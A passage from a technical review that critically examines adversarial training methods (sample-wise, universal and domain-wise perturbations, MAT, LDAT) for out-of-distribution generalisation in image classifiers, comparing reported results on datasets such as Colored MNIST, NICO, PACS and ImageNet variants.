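After $K$ rounds the network trains on the original images and all the generated ones. Volpi and colleagues started from 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on house numbers (SVHN), MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), computer-generated digits (SYN) and digits from envelopes (USPS). The ADA results are for $\gamma=1$ and four rounds, and ± gives the spread over repeated runs.

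| Test accuracy | ERM | ADA |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 ± 3.2% | 33.5 ± 2.9% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 ± 2.1% | 58.4 ± 2.4% |
| SYN | 40.6 ± 2.2% | 44.1 ± 1.3% |
| USPS | 78.9 ± 1.7% | 76.8 ± 2.1% |

With four rounds, all 11 values of $\gamma$ beat ERM's average on the first three test sets, so model selection does not explain the gains there. With one round and $\gamma=1$, though, the gains are at most 1.2 points. None of the 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and $K$ reached ERM's average on USPS, the test set that looks most like MNIST. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case objective, which favours distant domains over near ones.

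In another experiment, networks learned to label the parts of simulated street scenes, each training on one location in one weather condition. Networks trained on the highway scenes did better with ADA in all 50 comparisons. Networks trained on a New York-like city in spring did worse with it in 9 of 10. The table of these results has no error bars.

Yi and colleagues tried to turn the Wasserstein argument into a guarantee. Suppose that moving every training image by up to $2r$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm changes the loss by at most $\kappa$ on average. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\theta$, the worst-case risk over all distributions within distance $r$ differs from the training risk by at most

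$$\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\ln2+2\ln(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ the number of pixel values in an image, $D$ the largest $\ell_1$ distance between two images, and $n$ the number of training images. The first term nearly restates the assumption. The second term accounts for finite data and is too large to be useful for images. CIFAR10 has $d=3{,}072$. Take $D=307$, the distance between two images whose pixel values differ by 0.1 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r=1$, which is large enough for a perturbation to turn any black pixel white. The square root is then below 1 only if $n$ exceeds about $10^{2300}$, but CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images. Smaller radii require even more images. The rate of $1/\sqrt n+1/T$ that Yi and colleagues quote for $T$ training steps leaves out this constant.

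### Whether real shifts are nearby

A guarantee for nearby distributions is of little use if test domains are far away. A sketch might differ from the most similar training photograph by 0.6 in every pixel value because its background is white paper. That is 38 times the $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 that experimenters often use on ImageNet. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the $\ell_2$ distance would be about 233, and the largest $\ell_2$ radius in the experiments below is 5. Yi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their bounds do not cover ImageNet-R, for example, because most pixels change. Xin and colleagues also consider the small perturbations of AT a poor match for real shifts such as a change of background.

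A larger radius does not solve the problem, as the toy example of shape and colour shows. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data and 10% of the time in the test domain, so turning one distribution into the other means repainting 75% of the images. Each repainting moves colour between −1 and +1, a distance of 2, so the average squared distance is 0.75 × 4 = 3. But shape agrees with the label in 75% of the training images, and flipping the shape in all of them gives the same average squared distance. Any Wasserstein ball around the training data that contains the test domain therefore also contains a domain where shape is always wrong. In that ball, a constant guess has a better worst case than the shape classifier. The Wasserstein distance measures how far features move, which does not indicate which features are invariant.

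ADA measures distance in learned features, which helps only if the network has learned the right ones. If a network relies on colour, its hidden features for red and green digits will be very different. Changing a digit's colour then carries a large distance penalty, so ADA would tend to avoid that change, even though training on recoloured digits would teach the network not to rely on colour. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) raises the related difficulty that the distance constraint can keep the altered images close to the originals, when the aim is to imitate domains that differ from them.

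AT may still work on distant domains, since a network that ignores tiny changes in pixels may learn features that also transfer to sketches. The Wasserstein argument does not settle whether this happens, so it has to be tested by experiment.

### Shape, colour and an unseen input

For a linear model, one can solve the inner maximisation exactly. Let the score be $s=v_1x_1+v_2x_2+au$, with shape $x_1$, colour $x_2$ and the input $u$ that is always 0 in training. The worst perturbation lowers the score in favour of the true label by $\varepsilon\|(v_1,v_2,a)\|_q$, so the logistic loss becomes

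$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-ys+\varepsilon\|(v_1,v_2,a)\|_q}\big).$$

The weight $a$ has no effect on training scores, so ERM and IRM leave it at its starting value of 3. Under AT, a nonzero $a$ increases the norm and therefore the loss, so training drives $a$ to zero. If every test image has $u=1$ and colour keeps its training relation to the label, AT at a moderate radius reaches 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for ERM. This is the clearest benefit of AT under diversity shift, but weight decay has the same effect in this example.

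Adversarial training (AT) behaves differently under correlation shift. The table gives the weights that minimise the AT loss on the pooled data for $p=\infty$, and their accuracy after the relation between colour and label reverses.

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 1.10 | 1.73 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 1.48 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 10% |
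| 0.6 | 0 | 0.39 | 10% |

AT shrinks the weights on both features. Each weight reaches zero when $\varepsilon$ exceeds the feature's correlation with the label, which is 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour, so shape disappears first. With $p=2$, both weights instead reach zero together at $\varepsilon\approx0.86$, but colour has the larger weight until then, so test accuracy is still 10%. AT favours colour because it uses the pooled rate of 85%, at which colour is the better feature, and never compares the two training domains.

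The result changes if the features differ in scale. Suppose that colour takes the values −0.5 and +0.5, so that a perturbation of a given size is twice as large relative to it. With $p=\infty$, the weight on colour then reaches zero at $\varepsilon=0.35$, and for $\varepsilon$ between 0.35 and 0.5 the model uses shape alone and has 75% accuracy in the test domain. So AT can remove a spurious feature, but it selects features by their size and predictive power, not by their stability across domains. The actual Colored MNIST is not a favourable case for removing colour, because changing a digit's colour moves every pixel of its strokes from one colour channel to another.

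### Corruptions and changes of style

AT gets its best results on corrupted images. CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C apply 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ordinary test images. Yi and colleagues trained a ResNet34, a standard image network, with and without AT. They averaged accuracy over the corruptions, at the highest severity for CIFAR10-C and over all five severities for ImageNet-C.

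| Training | CIFAR10 | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 57.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| AT, $\ell_2$ | 94.9% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 36.3% |
| AT, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.5% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 33.4% |

These figures have no error bars, but most of the gaps are far larger than the usual variation between runs. The results for individual corruptions differ widely from the averages. On CIFAR10-C, $\ell_\infty$ AT raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 34.8% to 80.2%, but lowered it from 67.0% to 41.0% under fog and from 36.8% to 16.1% under changed contrast. Noise changes every pixel slightly, much like an adversarial perturbation. Fog and contrast changes rescale the whole image, and Yi and colleagues suspect that they rescale the perturbations too.

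Accuracy on CIFAR10-C rose and then fell as the training radius increased, since a larger radius makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) similarly finds that even simple adversarial training is a strong baseline on corruptions if one chooses the radius carefully for the problem, which would be hard for a user who does not know the corruption in advance.

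Yi and colleagues' other reported gains are modest. Standard pre-training on ImageNet followed by standard training on CIFAR10 gave 69.7% on CIFAR10-C, and adversarial pre-training gave 70.6% or 70.7%, depending on the norm. They also applied AT to the word embeddings of BERT, a language model. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, sentiment classifiers trained on short film reviews and tested on long ones improved from 90.1% to 91.5%, and those trained on long reviews and tested on short ones improved from 87.0% to 88.5%.

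Changes of style are a harder test than corruptions, and AT did badly on them. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) compared training methods on ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions. A standard ResNet-50 had an error of 63.9%, and one trained with $\ell_\infty$ AT of radius 4/255 had an error of 68.6%. AT narrowed the gap in error between renditions and ordinary images from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because it raised the error on ordinary images from 7.9% to 25.1%. Combining two data-augmentation methods, which distort the training images in more varied ways, lowered the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2% and left the error on ordinary images almost unchanged at 8.0%.

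AT did no better on datasets with several domains. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared AT with ERM on four such datasets, using one fixed set of hyperparameters. Average accuracy was 71.2% for AT and 71.1% for ERM. On OfficeHome, which has diversity shift, accuracy was 59.9 ± 0.4% for AT and 59.6 ± 0.0% for ERM. Raising the perturbation radius made AT much worse on NICO, but not when all images in a domain shared the same perturbation.

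### How AT can increase reliance on the background

The background of a photograph, unlike colour in the toy example, usually adds no information about the label once the object is known. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that AT can make a model rely on even this kind of spurious feature.

They study linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The target is $Y=\langle X,\theta^*\rangle+W$, where $W$ is noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and $\theta^*$ is zero on all spurious features. The spurious features are correlated with the invariant ones but add nothing once those are known, so ERM with unlimited data ignores them. For a predictor with weights $\theta$, the worst perturbation adds $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to the size of every error. Averaging the squares gives the AT loss

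$$L(\theta)=(1-c^2)\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*)+\sigma_w^2$ is the ordinary squared error and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

The theorem of Moayeri and colleagues establishes only this formula and its convexity. Their conclusions about the norms come from minimising the formula numerically, mainly with two invariant and three spurious features. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with $\varepsilon$. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it rose only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the invariant ones.

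One can derive the result by hand with one invariant and one spurious feature. Let $x_1$ be invariant with variance 1 and $\theta^*_1=1$, and let $x_2$ be spurious with standard deviation $s$ and a positive correlation $\rho$ with $x_1$. Adversarial training shrinks the weight on $x_1$ below 1, which leaves part of $Y$ unexplained, and $x_2$ can predict some of what remains.

- **$\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.** The penalty uses $\|\theta\|_\infty$ or $\|\theta\|_2$. Neither norm changes, to first order, when the weight on $x_2$ rises from zero, so the first bit of reliance on $x_2$ is free and AT always uses it.
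- **$\ell_\infty$ attacks.** The penalty uses $\|\theta\|_1$, which rises at once. Setting the derivatives of $L$ to zero shows that $x_2$ gets a positive weight only if $s\rho>1$. Since $\rho$ is below 1, its scale must be larger than that of $x_1$.

For $\rho=0.5$ and $s=1$, $\ell_2$ training raises the weight on $x_2$ from zero towards half the weight on $x_1$ as $\varepsilon$ grows. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference between norms to the attacker's budget. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker has one budget for all features, so it must spread its perturbation more thinly when the model uses more features. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by $\varepsilon$, however many the model uses.

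The analysis assumes unlimited data and spurious features that occupy their own part of the input. A background satisfies the second assumption fairly well, and an object's colour does not. Moayeri and colleagues therefore turned to images, with 20 adversarially trained networks (ResNet18 and ResNet50, two norms, five radii each) and a standard network of each size. They used two datasets that paste objects onto new backgrounds:

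- **ImageNet-9** has one test set with backgrounds from the same class as the object and another with random backgrounds. The difference in accuracy between them was larger than the standard network's for 9 of 10 $\ell_2$ networks and 5 of 10 $\ell_\infty$ networks. For the ResNet50 with the largest $\ell_2$ radius, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its value, against 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.
- **Waterbirds** asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and 95% of the training images show it on the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network. Breaking the match cost more accuracy than in the standard network for all 10 $\ell_2$ networks and 6 of 10 $\ell_\infty$ networks.

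The evidence is fairly convincing for $\ell_2$, but the $\ell_\infty$ results are close to what chance would produce. The 20 networks use the same training data and only two architectures, so they are not 20 independent tests. Six other architectures showed the same pattern for $\ell_2$, and in some cases $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory does not explain.

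AT also makes networks less accurate in general. The ResNet50 trained with the largest $\ell_2$ radius has 56.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, against 75.8% for the standard one. A less accurate network might rely on backgrounds because it recognises objects less well, so standard networks of equally low accuracy would have been a useful control.

To allow for this loss, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under shift by its accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, this ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. On ImageNet-C, which keeps each object on its usual background, it was about the same for all networks. They conclude that AT hurts only when a shift breaks spurious correlations. But ObjectNet changes the rotation of objects and the viewpoint as well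 as the background, so backgrounds may not fully explain the lower ratio.

The constant ratio for ImageNet-C is hard to reconcile with the table from Yi and colleagues, where the ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.49 with $\ell_2$ AT. The two groups used different networks and selections of corruptions, but the standard network of Yi and colleagues also looks unusually fragile, since its accuracy drops from 74.0% to 33.7% when only the brightness changes. The gain on ImageNet-C may therefore be much smaller with a stronger baseline.

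Moayeri and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, testing whether a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR10 images red or green so that the tint predicted which half of the classes an image belonged to, then trained networks with standard training. Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate under attack on test images with the same correlation. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the common $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, so a perturbation within that radius could not remove it.

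## Perturbations shared by a whole domain

In sample-wise AT, every photograph of a cow gets its own perturbation, which can follow the outline of that cow. A perturbation shared by a thousand photographs cannot do this, because the cows stand in different places and poses. It can raise the loss on most photographs only by changing something they have in common. Xin and colleagues argue that, within one domain, this is mostly the background. Training with the shared perturbation should then make the network rely less on the background and more on the animal.

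They illustrate the idea with photographs from NICO. Pictures taken on grass have a large green area that varies slowly from pixel to pixel, while each animal has an intricate shape and texture of its own. They also cite Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that shared perturbations lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and think this fits the statistics of backgrounds. This is plausible, but patterns in a low-dimensional subspace need not be backgrounds, so the idea needs testing.

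### Universal and domain-wise adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced shared perturbations in 2017 as a way to attack networks. As *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) explains, the attacker looks for one vector $v$, with norm at most $\xi$, such that

$$\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\quad\text{for most images } x,$$

where $\hat k(x)$ is the label that the network assigns to $x$. The algorithm goes through the images one at a time. It adds to $v$ the smallest change that pushes the current image across a class boundary, then shrinks $v$ back to the permitted norm. People can't see the result, but it fools most of the networks' predictions.

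Universal adversarial training (UAT) is a defence against this attack:

$$\min_f\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y),$$

where $D$ is the pooled training data. In sample-wise AT, the maximum is inside the average, so each image has its own worst case. Here it is outside, and a single $\delta$ has to serve for all images. According to *AdaptGuard* (2023), a paper on defending adapted models against universal attacks, one can solve this problem with stochastic gradient steps on the network and the perturbation, either alternating or simultaneous.

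Domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), which Xin and colleagues proposed, gives each training domain its own perturbation:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e\ \max_{\|\delta_e\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\,\ell(f(x+\delta_e),y).$$

The algorithm starts with a random $\delta_e$ for each domain and repeats these steps for every domain in turn:

1. Draw a batch of images from the domain.
2. Move $\delta_e$ one step in the direction that raises the average loss on the batch.
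3. Shrink $\delta_e$ back to radius $\varepsilon$ if it is too large.
4. Add $\delta_e$ to every image in the batch, and update the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

The perturbation carries over from one batch to the next, so it gradually reflects the whole domain. Each batch needs two gradient computations, compared with eleven for the ten-step PGD that Xin and colleagues used for sample-wise AT. On NICO, they also capped each image's loss at 2 when computing the perturbation, as Shafahi and colleagues suggested for UAT. Without a cap, a perturbation could raise the average loss by making predictions extremely wrong on a few images without affecting the rest.

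### What averaging removes

The gradient of the loss with respect to image $i$ is $g+r_i$, where $g$ is the average over the domain and $r_i$ is that image's deviation from the average. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss on the image by $\langle g+r_i,\delta\rangle$. The $r_i$ sum to zero over the domain, so a shared perturbation changes the average loss by $\langle g,\delta\rangle$. If its $\ell_2$ norm is at most $\varepsilon$, the shared perturbation that raises the average loss most points along $g$ and raises it by $\varepsilon\|g\|$. Xin and colleagues also use this averaged gradient to relate DAT to IRMv1.

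Sample-wise perturbations of the same radius raise the loss by $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|g+r_i\|$, which can be far more than a shared perturbation raises it. If each $r_i$ is ten times as long as $g$ and at right angles to it, sample-wise perturbations raise the loss about ten times as much.

Averaging perturbations over a domain also removes their dependence on the label, which the argument about backgrounds overlooks. In the toy example of shape and colour, adding the same $\delta$ to every input moves every score by the same amount. If the scores go down, the loss rises for examples labelled +1 but falls for those labelled −1, and with balanced classes the two effects nearly cancel. With the ERM weights (1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour) and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2, sample-wise perturbations raise the average loss from 0.354 to 0.497, while the most harmful shared perturbation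 raises it only to 0.372.

A background that predicts the label behaves like colour in this example. Making scenes look less snowy would raise the loss on vehicles that a network recognises by the snow, but lower it on animals standing in the snow, so the two effects tend to cancel out. They cancel only partly when one class dominates a domain, or when the network responds to the same change differently in different images. Universal attacks do work on deep networks, so some shared directions do not cancel out. But the directions linked to the label cancel most readily, and these are the ones we would want to remove.

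### Mixtures and low-rank perturbations

Wang and colleagues proposed two variants of DAT, both with one perturbation per domain. In MAT, this perturbation is a weighted average of $k$ learned ones:

$$\delta^e=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i^e\,\delta_i^e,\qquad \|\delta_i^e\|_p\le\varepsilon,\quad \alpha_i^e\ge0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^k\alpha_i^e=1.$$

One gradient step per batch updates both the $\delta_i^e$ and their weights. In LDAT, the perturbation of each colour channel is a matrix product,

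$$\delta^e=A^eB^e,\qquad \|\delta^e\|_p\le\varepsilon,$$

where $A^e$ has $N$ rows and $l$ columns, $B^e$ has $l$ rows and $N$ columns, and $N$ is the width of the image in pixels. The rank of the product is at most $l$. A picture with sky of one shade above and ground of another below has rank 1, because every row is constant, whereas the outline of an animal needs a much higher rank. A low-rank perturbation is therefore better suited to simple backgrounds than to objects.

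| Method | Perturbations | Restriction on each perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| AT | One per image | Radius $\varepsilon$ |
| UAT | One for all training data | Radius $\varepsilon$ |
| DAT | One per domain | Radius $\varepsilon$ |
| MAT | One per domain, mixed from $k$ | Radius $\varepsilon$ |
| LDAT | One per domain | Radius $\varepsilon$ and rank at most $l$ |

MAT allows the same perturbations as DAT because a weighted average of vectors within radius $\varepsilon$ is itself within radius $\varepsilon$, and any vector within that radius is the average of $k$ copies of itself. The two methods therefore have the same objective. Every image in a domain gets the same mixture, so only one perturbation is available in the domain whatever $k$ is, although Wang and colleagues describe MAT as reducing that number from the number of images to $k$.

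MAT can still train differently. The gradient with respect to each $\delta_i^e$ contains the factor $\alpha_i^e$, so with equal weights the mixture moves only $1/k$ as far per step as a single perturbation would. Its random components also partly cancel at the start. A larger $k$ therefore mainly makes the perturbation start smaller and grow more slowly. The published algorithm lists no step to keep the weights summing to 1 during training, so the mixture could drift outside the radius.

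LDAT restricts perturbations substantially for photographs but only slightly for Colored MNIST. Matrices of rank 20 have 8,560 out of 50,176 degrees of freedom for a 224 × 224 channel, and 720 out of 784 for a 28 × 28 channel.

### Growing perturbations on NICO

Wang and colleagues compared shared and sample-wise perturbations by training networks on NICO with perturbations of increasing size. They call the shared version UAT, but it is really DAT because they gave each domain its own perturbation. AT's accuracy fell steeply as the perturbations grew. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues say the shared version kept its accuracy, and they give the norm as $\ell_2$. In the conference version, they give the norm as $\ell_\infty$ and claim only that the shared version does better than AT when the norm is large.

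They attribute the difference to the structure of backgrounds, which contain recurring parts such as grass and snow. A simpler explanation is that, at equal radius, a shared perturbation is a weaker attack than sample-wise ones, so it disturbs training less whether or not it is related to the background. A fairer test would compare the methods at radii that raise the training loss equally, or use a random shared pattern as a control.

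Xin and colleagues also varied the radius on NICO, with the $\ell_2$ norm. They used a separate OOD validation domain to choose models. The table gives test accuracy for different ranges of radius and step size.

| Radius | Step 0.0001–0.001 | Step 0.001–0.01 | Step 0.01–0.1 | Step 0.1–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01–0.1 | 72.6 ± 1.7% | 72.0 ± 2.1% | 68.9 ± 1.5% | |
| 0.1–1 | | 71.2 ± 0.4% | 66.6 ± 1.7% | 69.4 ± 0.4% |
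| 1–10 | | 64.6 ± 0.3% | 67.9 ± 2.0% | 67.4 ± 0.4% |

DAT's accuracy falls with the radius, by up to eight points. The highest accuracy in the table, 72.6%, is also the figure Xin and colleagues report for DAT in their main comparison, where ERM has 72.1 ± 1.6%. If they chose these ranges from this table, they used the test domain, although they picked the individual models without it.

The best radii are also tiny. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.1 changes each value by about 0.00026 on a scale from 0 to 1, one-fifteenth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. If snow and grass differ by 0.3 in each value, the distance between them is over a thousand times the radius. A perturbation this small cannot hide a background and may hardly affect training, which would explain why DAT and ERM score about the same.

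With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Xin and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Accuracy was 68.5 ± 0.2% for radii from 0.001 to 0.01, 67.9 ± 2.4% from 0.01 to 0.1, and 72.5 ± 1.6% from 0.1 to 1. This agrees better with the conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper, since large radii did not reduce accuracy. But radii in the last range allow clearly visible changes to every pixel, and DAT still did no better than ERM.

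NICO is an odd choice for studying backgrounds shared by a whole domain. Xin and colleagues used the split by Ye and colleagues, in which each training domain mixes snow, beach, forest and grass, so a background such as grass is shared by only some of the images in a domain.

### Attention heatmaps

Both groups illustrate their claims with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. In the NICO images that Xin and colleagues show, the DAT network's heatmaps cover the animal or vehicle, while those of ERM and AT spread into the scenery. Wang and colleagues show similar pictures for MAT and LDAT, using the best-performing model for each method. They also conclude from one such image that MAT handles complex backgrounds better than LDAT.

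Neither group measured how much of the highlighted area falls on the object across the whole test set, so the pictures may not be typical, and the accuracies suggest they aren't. In NICO's test domain, a network that used only the background would be right about 10% of the time. ERM scores 72.1%, so it must already be recognising most objects. DAT scores only half a point higher, so a general shift of attention is unlikely.

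### Swapped backgrounds

Xin and colleagues tested background removal in one experiment. They trained a pre-trained ResNet-18 on 4,185 images from Mixed-Same, the ImageNet-9 set with backgrounds from the object's own class, and tested it on 4,185 from Mixed-Rand, the set with random backgrounds. ERM scored 71.9% and DAT 72.6%. They conclude from this that DAT generalises better "by effectively removing background information".

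The gap of 0.7 points amounts to 29 images. Xin and colleagues give no error bars and don't say how they selected the models. If only one of the two networks was right on 10% of the images, chance alone would produce gaps with a standard deviation of about half a point, before counting variation between training runs. Two equally good methods could easily differ by 0.7 points.

Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret, because there is no comparison on images with matching backgrounds. If DAT were also 0.7 points better on those images, it would be a slightly better classifier overall. The two test sets come from one subset of ImageNet, so they may also contain the same objects, in which case the networks had already seen every test object on another background.

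The experiment also has a single training domain, so it tests UAT. The backgrounds in that domain differ from class to class, which makes them useful for prediction. This spurious feature is therefore not common to all the images, and the hypothesis gives no clear reason to expect a shared perturbation to remove it.

### One perturbation or one per domain

Domain-wise perturbations have their largest effect on Colored MNIST, where Xin and colleagues held out each of three domains in turn and used test-domain validation.

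| Colour agrees with label in the test domain | ERM | UAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.3 ± 0.6% | 75.3 ± 6.4% | 78.5 ± 4.8% |
| 80% | 73.1 ± 0.3% | 71.9 ± 0.7% | 79.3 ± 0.2% |
| 10% | 30.0 ± 0.3% | 29.0 ± 0.2% | 47.5 ± 2.6% |
| Average | 58.5 ± 0.3% | 58.7 ± 2.3% | 68.4 ± 2.0% |

DAT beats UAT by almost ten points on average, so using a separate perturbation for each domain clearly has an effect. But with training-domain validation, the averages are 52.0 ± 0.1% for UAT and 52.1 ± 0.1% for DAT, so a user without test data would see no difference.

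DAT probably does not remove colour, even in the models chosen on test data. A network that ignores colour can score at most about 75% in any domain. DAT scores 79.3 ± 0.2% in the second domain, which is above that limit, and 47.5% in the last, which is still below chance, so those networks must have used colour.

This is puzzling, because when the second domain is held out, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other. Across both it agrees half the time, so colour is useless to a network that can't tell the domains apart. DAT adds one pattern to every image in one training domain and a different pattern to every image in the other, which may make the domains distinguishable. A network could then learn to follow colour when it detects one pattern and do the opposite when it detects the other.

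Test images carry neither pattern, so whether the network follows colour on them could vary by chance between runs, and test-domain validation would select the runs that happened to do well. ERM and UAT do not mark the domains in this way. Xin and colleagues searched radii from 0.1 to 100 on this dataset. The larger radii would allow very conspicuous patterns, since an image with every value at its maximum has a norm of only about 40. This explanation is speculative, but one could test it by adding each domain's perturbation to the test images and checking whether the predictions change.

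Xin and colleagues also tested whether DAT amounts to an ensemble of separately trained models. They trained a UAT model on each domain and combined the models' predictions by voting. The ensemble scored 58.2 ± 2.3% on Colored MNIST and 60.8 ± 0.2% on NICO, while DAT scored 68.4 ± 2.0% and 72.6 ± 1.7%. DAT is evidently not such an ensemble, but the comparison is weak evidence about perturbations because each UAT model was trained on only one domain. An ensemble of ERM models would have been the right control, because splitting the data lowers accuracy even without perturbations. On NICO, ERM averages 63.2 ± 2.9% when trained on one domain at a time, about nine points below the 72.1% it reaches when trained on both.

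### Batch size, mixtures and rank

If DAT works by capturing what a domain's images have in common, larger batches should help, because they give a better estimate of the average gradient. Xin and colleagues plotted test accuracy on PACS against batch size for their randomly drawn settings and found a positive correlation, which they take as support for their hypothesis. But larger batches also make the weight updates less noisy, which could help ERM just as much, and Xin and colleagues show no such plot for ERM.

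Wang and colleagues tested how the number of perturbations in MAT and the rank in LDAT affect accuracy on Colored MNIST. They tested only on the domain where the colours reverse and used test-domain validation for their main results, shown in the first row. ERM scored 28.1 ± 1.5% in the same set-up. The ± figures in the main results are standard errors over three runs.

| Value of $k$ (MAT) or $l$ (LDAT) | MAT | LDAT |
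|---|---|---|
| $k$ from 5 to 20, $l$ from 10 to 20 | 65.4 ± 8.1% | 52.5 ± 5.4% |
| 200 | 34.9 ± 20.2% | 24.9 ± 8.9% |
| 500 | 25.6 ± 8.5% | 19.0 ± 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 23.4 ± 10.8% | 10.3 ± 0.1% |

The error bars are very large. If those for $k=200$ are also standard errors over three runs, individual accuracies of 15%, 15% and 75% would produce about 34.9 ± 20.2%. MAT may therefore succeed in some runs and fail in others, in which case the averages would not be close to the accuracy of any single trained model.

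Wang and colleagues see the drop as evidence for low-rank structure, but neither method loses any such structure between the rows for 200 and 1,000. MAT allows the same perturbations at every $k$. A 28 × 28 matrix can't have a rank above 28, so an $l$ of 200 or more doesn't restrict LDAT. Any real change between those rows must therefore come from the optimisation. For MAT, a very large $k$ makes the perturbation small and slow to change, so training should come close to ERM. The accuracies at 500 and 1,000 are near ERM's.

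MAT's 65.4% corresponds to DAT's 47.5 ± 2.6% in the reversed domain, not to DAT's average of 68.4%. Since the two methods have the same objective, the gap is further evidence that results on this dataset depend heavily on optimisation details.

On photographs, accuracy depends less on the settings and shows no clear trend. With the other hyperparameters fixed, LDAT's accuracy on PACS was 79.4 ± 0.5% at rank 5, 82.2 ± 0.6% at rank 10, 80.1 ± 0.4% at rank 15 and 79.9 ± 0.4% at rank 20. There is no obvious reason for rank 10 to do best, so the error bars probably understate the variation between runs. MAT ranged from 80.6 ± 0.8% to 82.3 ± 0.5%, and ERM scored 79.7%.

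Wang and colleagues say that a single setting for each method, $k=10$ for MAT and $l=15$ for LDAT, beats ERM on PACS, NICO and VLCS, a dataset that combines four collections of photographs. On NICO, LDAT scores 70.0 ± 1.1% and ERM scores 69.7 ± 1.0%. But the paper also reports 70.7 ± 1.0% on NICO for ERM with fixed hyperparameters, which would put ERM ahead of LDAT. They also used test accuracies on PACS to narrow the hyperparameter search ranges for their main experiments.

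### Training on a single domain

DAT becomes UAT when there is only one training domain. Xin and colleagues trained networks on one domain at a time, tested them on the others and averaged the results. They selected models as Ye and colleagues did, using test data for selection only on Colored MNIST.

| Training on one domain | ERM | DAT (= UAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 45.8 ± 0.7% | 46.0 ± 2.0% |
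| NICO | 63.2 ± 2.9% | 64.4 ± 0.7% |
| PACS | 59.8 ± 1.6% | 59.9 ± 2.4% |
| Terra Incognita | 27.3 ± 4.0% | 28.1 ± 4.0% |

None of the differences exceeds its error bars, but the PACS average combines larger changes in opposite directions. DAT did better than ERM after training on sketches (57.3% against 53.2%) and cartoons (73.7% against 69.3%), but worse after training on paintings (67.5% against 73.5%) and photographs (41.0% against 43.1%). This pattern is the best evidence for the hypothesis in either paper, because sketches and many cartoons have a plain background that all the images share, and paintings and photographs mostly do not. There are only four comparisons, and nobody predicted the pattern beforehand, but the experiment would be worth repeating with more runs.

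Xin and colleagues also trained on MNIST and tested on the other four digit datasets that Volpi and colleagues used for ADA. DAT averaged 52.1% accuracy and ERM 49.3%, but the ERM figures came from an earlier paper and have no error bars. On the same test sets, the ERM networks of Volpi and colleagues averaged 50.7%, which would halve DAT's gain, and their ADA networks averaged 53.2%. DAT gained 4.4 points over ERM on USPS, which looks most like MNIST, and 3.1 points on MNIST-M. One would expect the largest gain on MNIST-M, because its backgrounds are coloured, whereas MNIST digits all share a black background.

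With training on a single PACS domain, MAT averages 81.0% and LDAT 81.2% in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, against 59.9% for DAT in those of Xin and colleagues. After training only on sketches, MAT classifies 93.3% of photographs correctly and DAT 56.4 ± 1.1%. Both groups used the same kind of network, and MAT and DAT have the same objective, so the perturbations are unlikely to explain the gap. MAT's average is also close to its 82.3 ± 0.5% with three training domains, which raises doubt about whether the networks were trained on only one domain. Wang and colleagues compare their methods with another published method but not with ERM, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the perturbations.

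### Later methods

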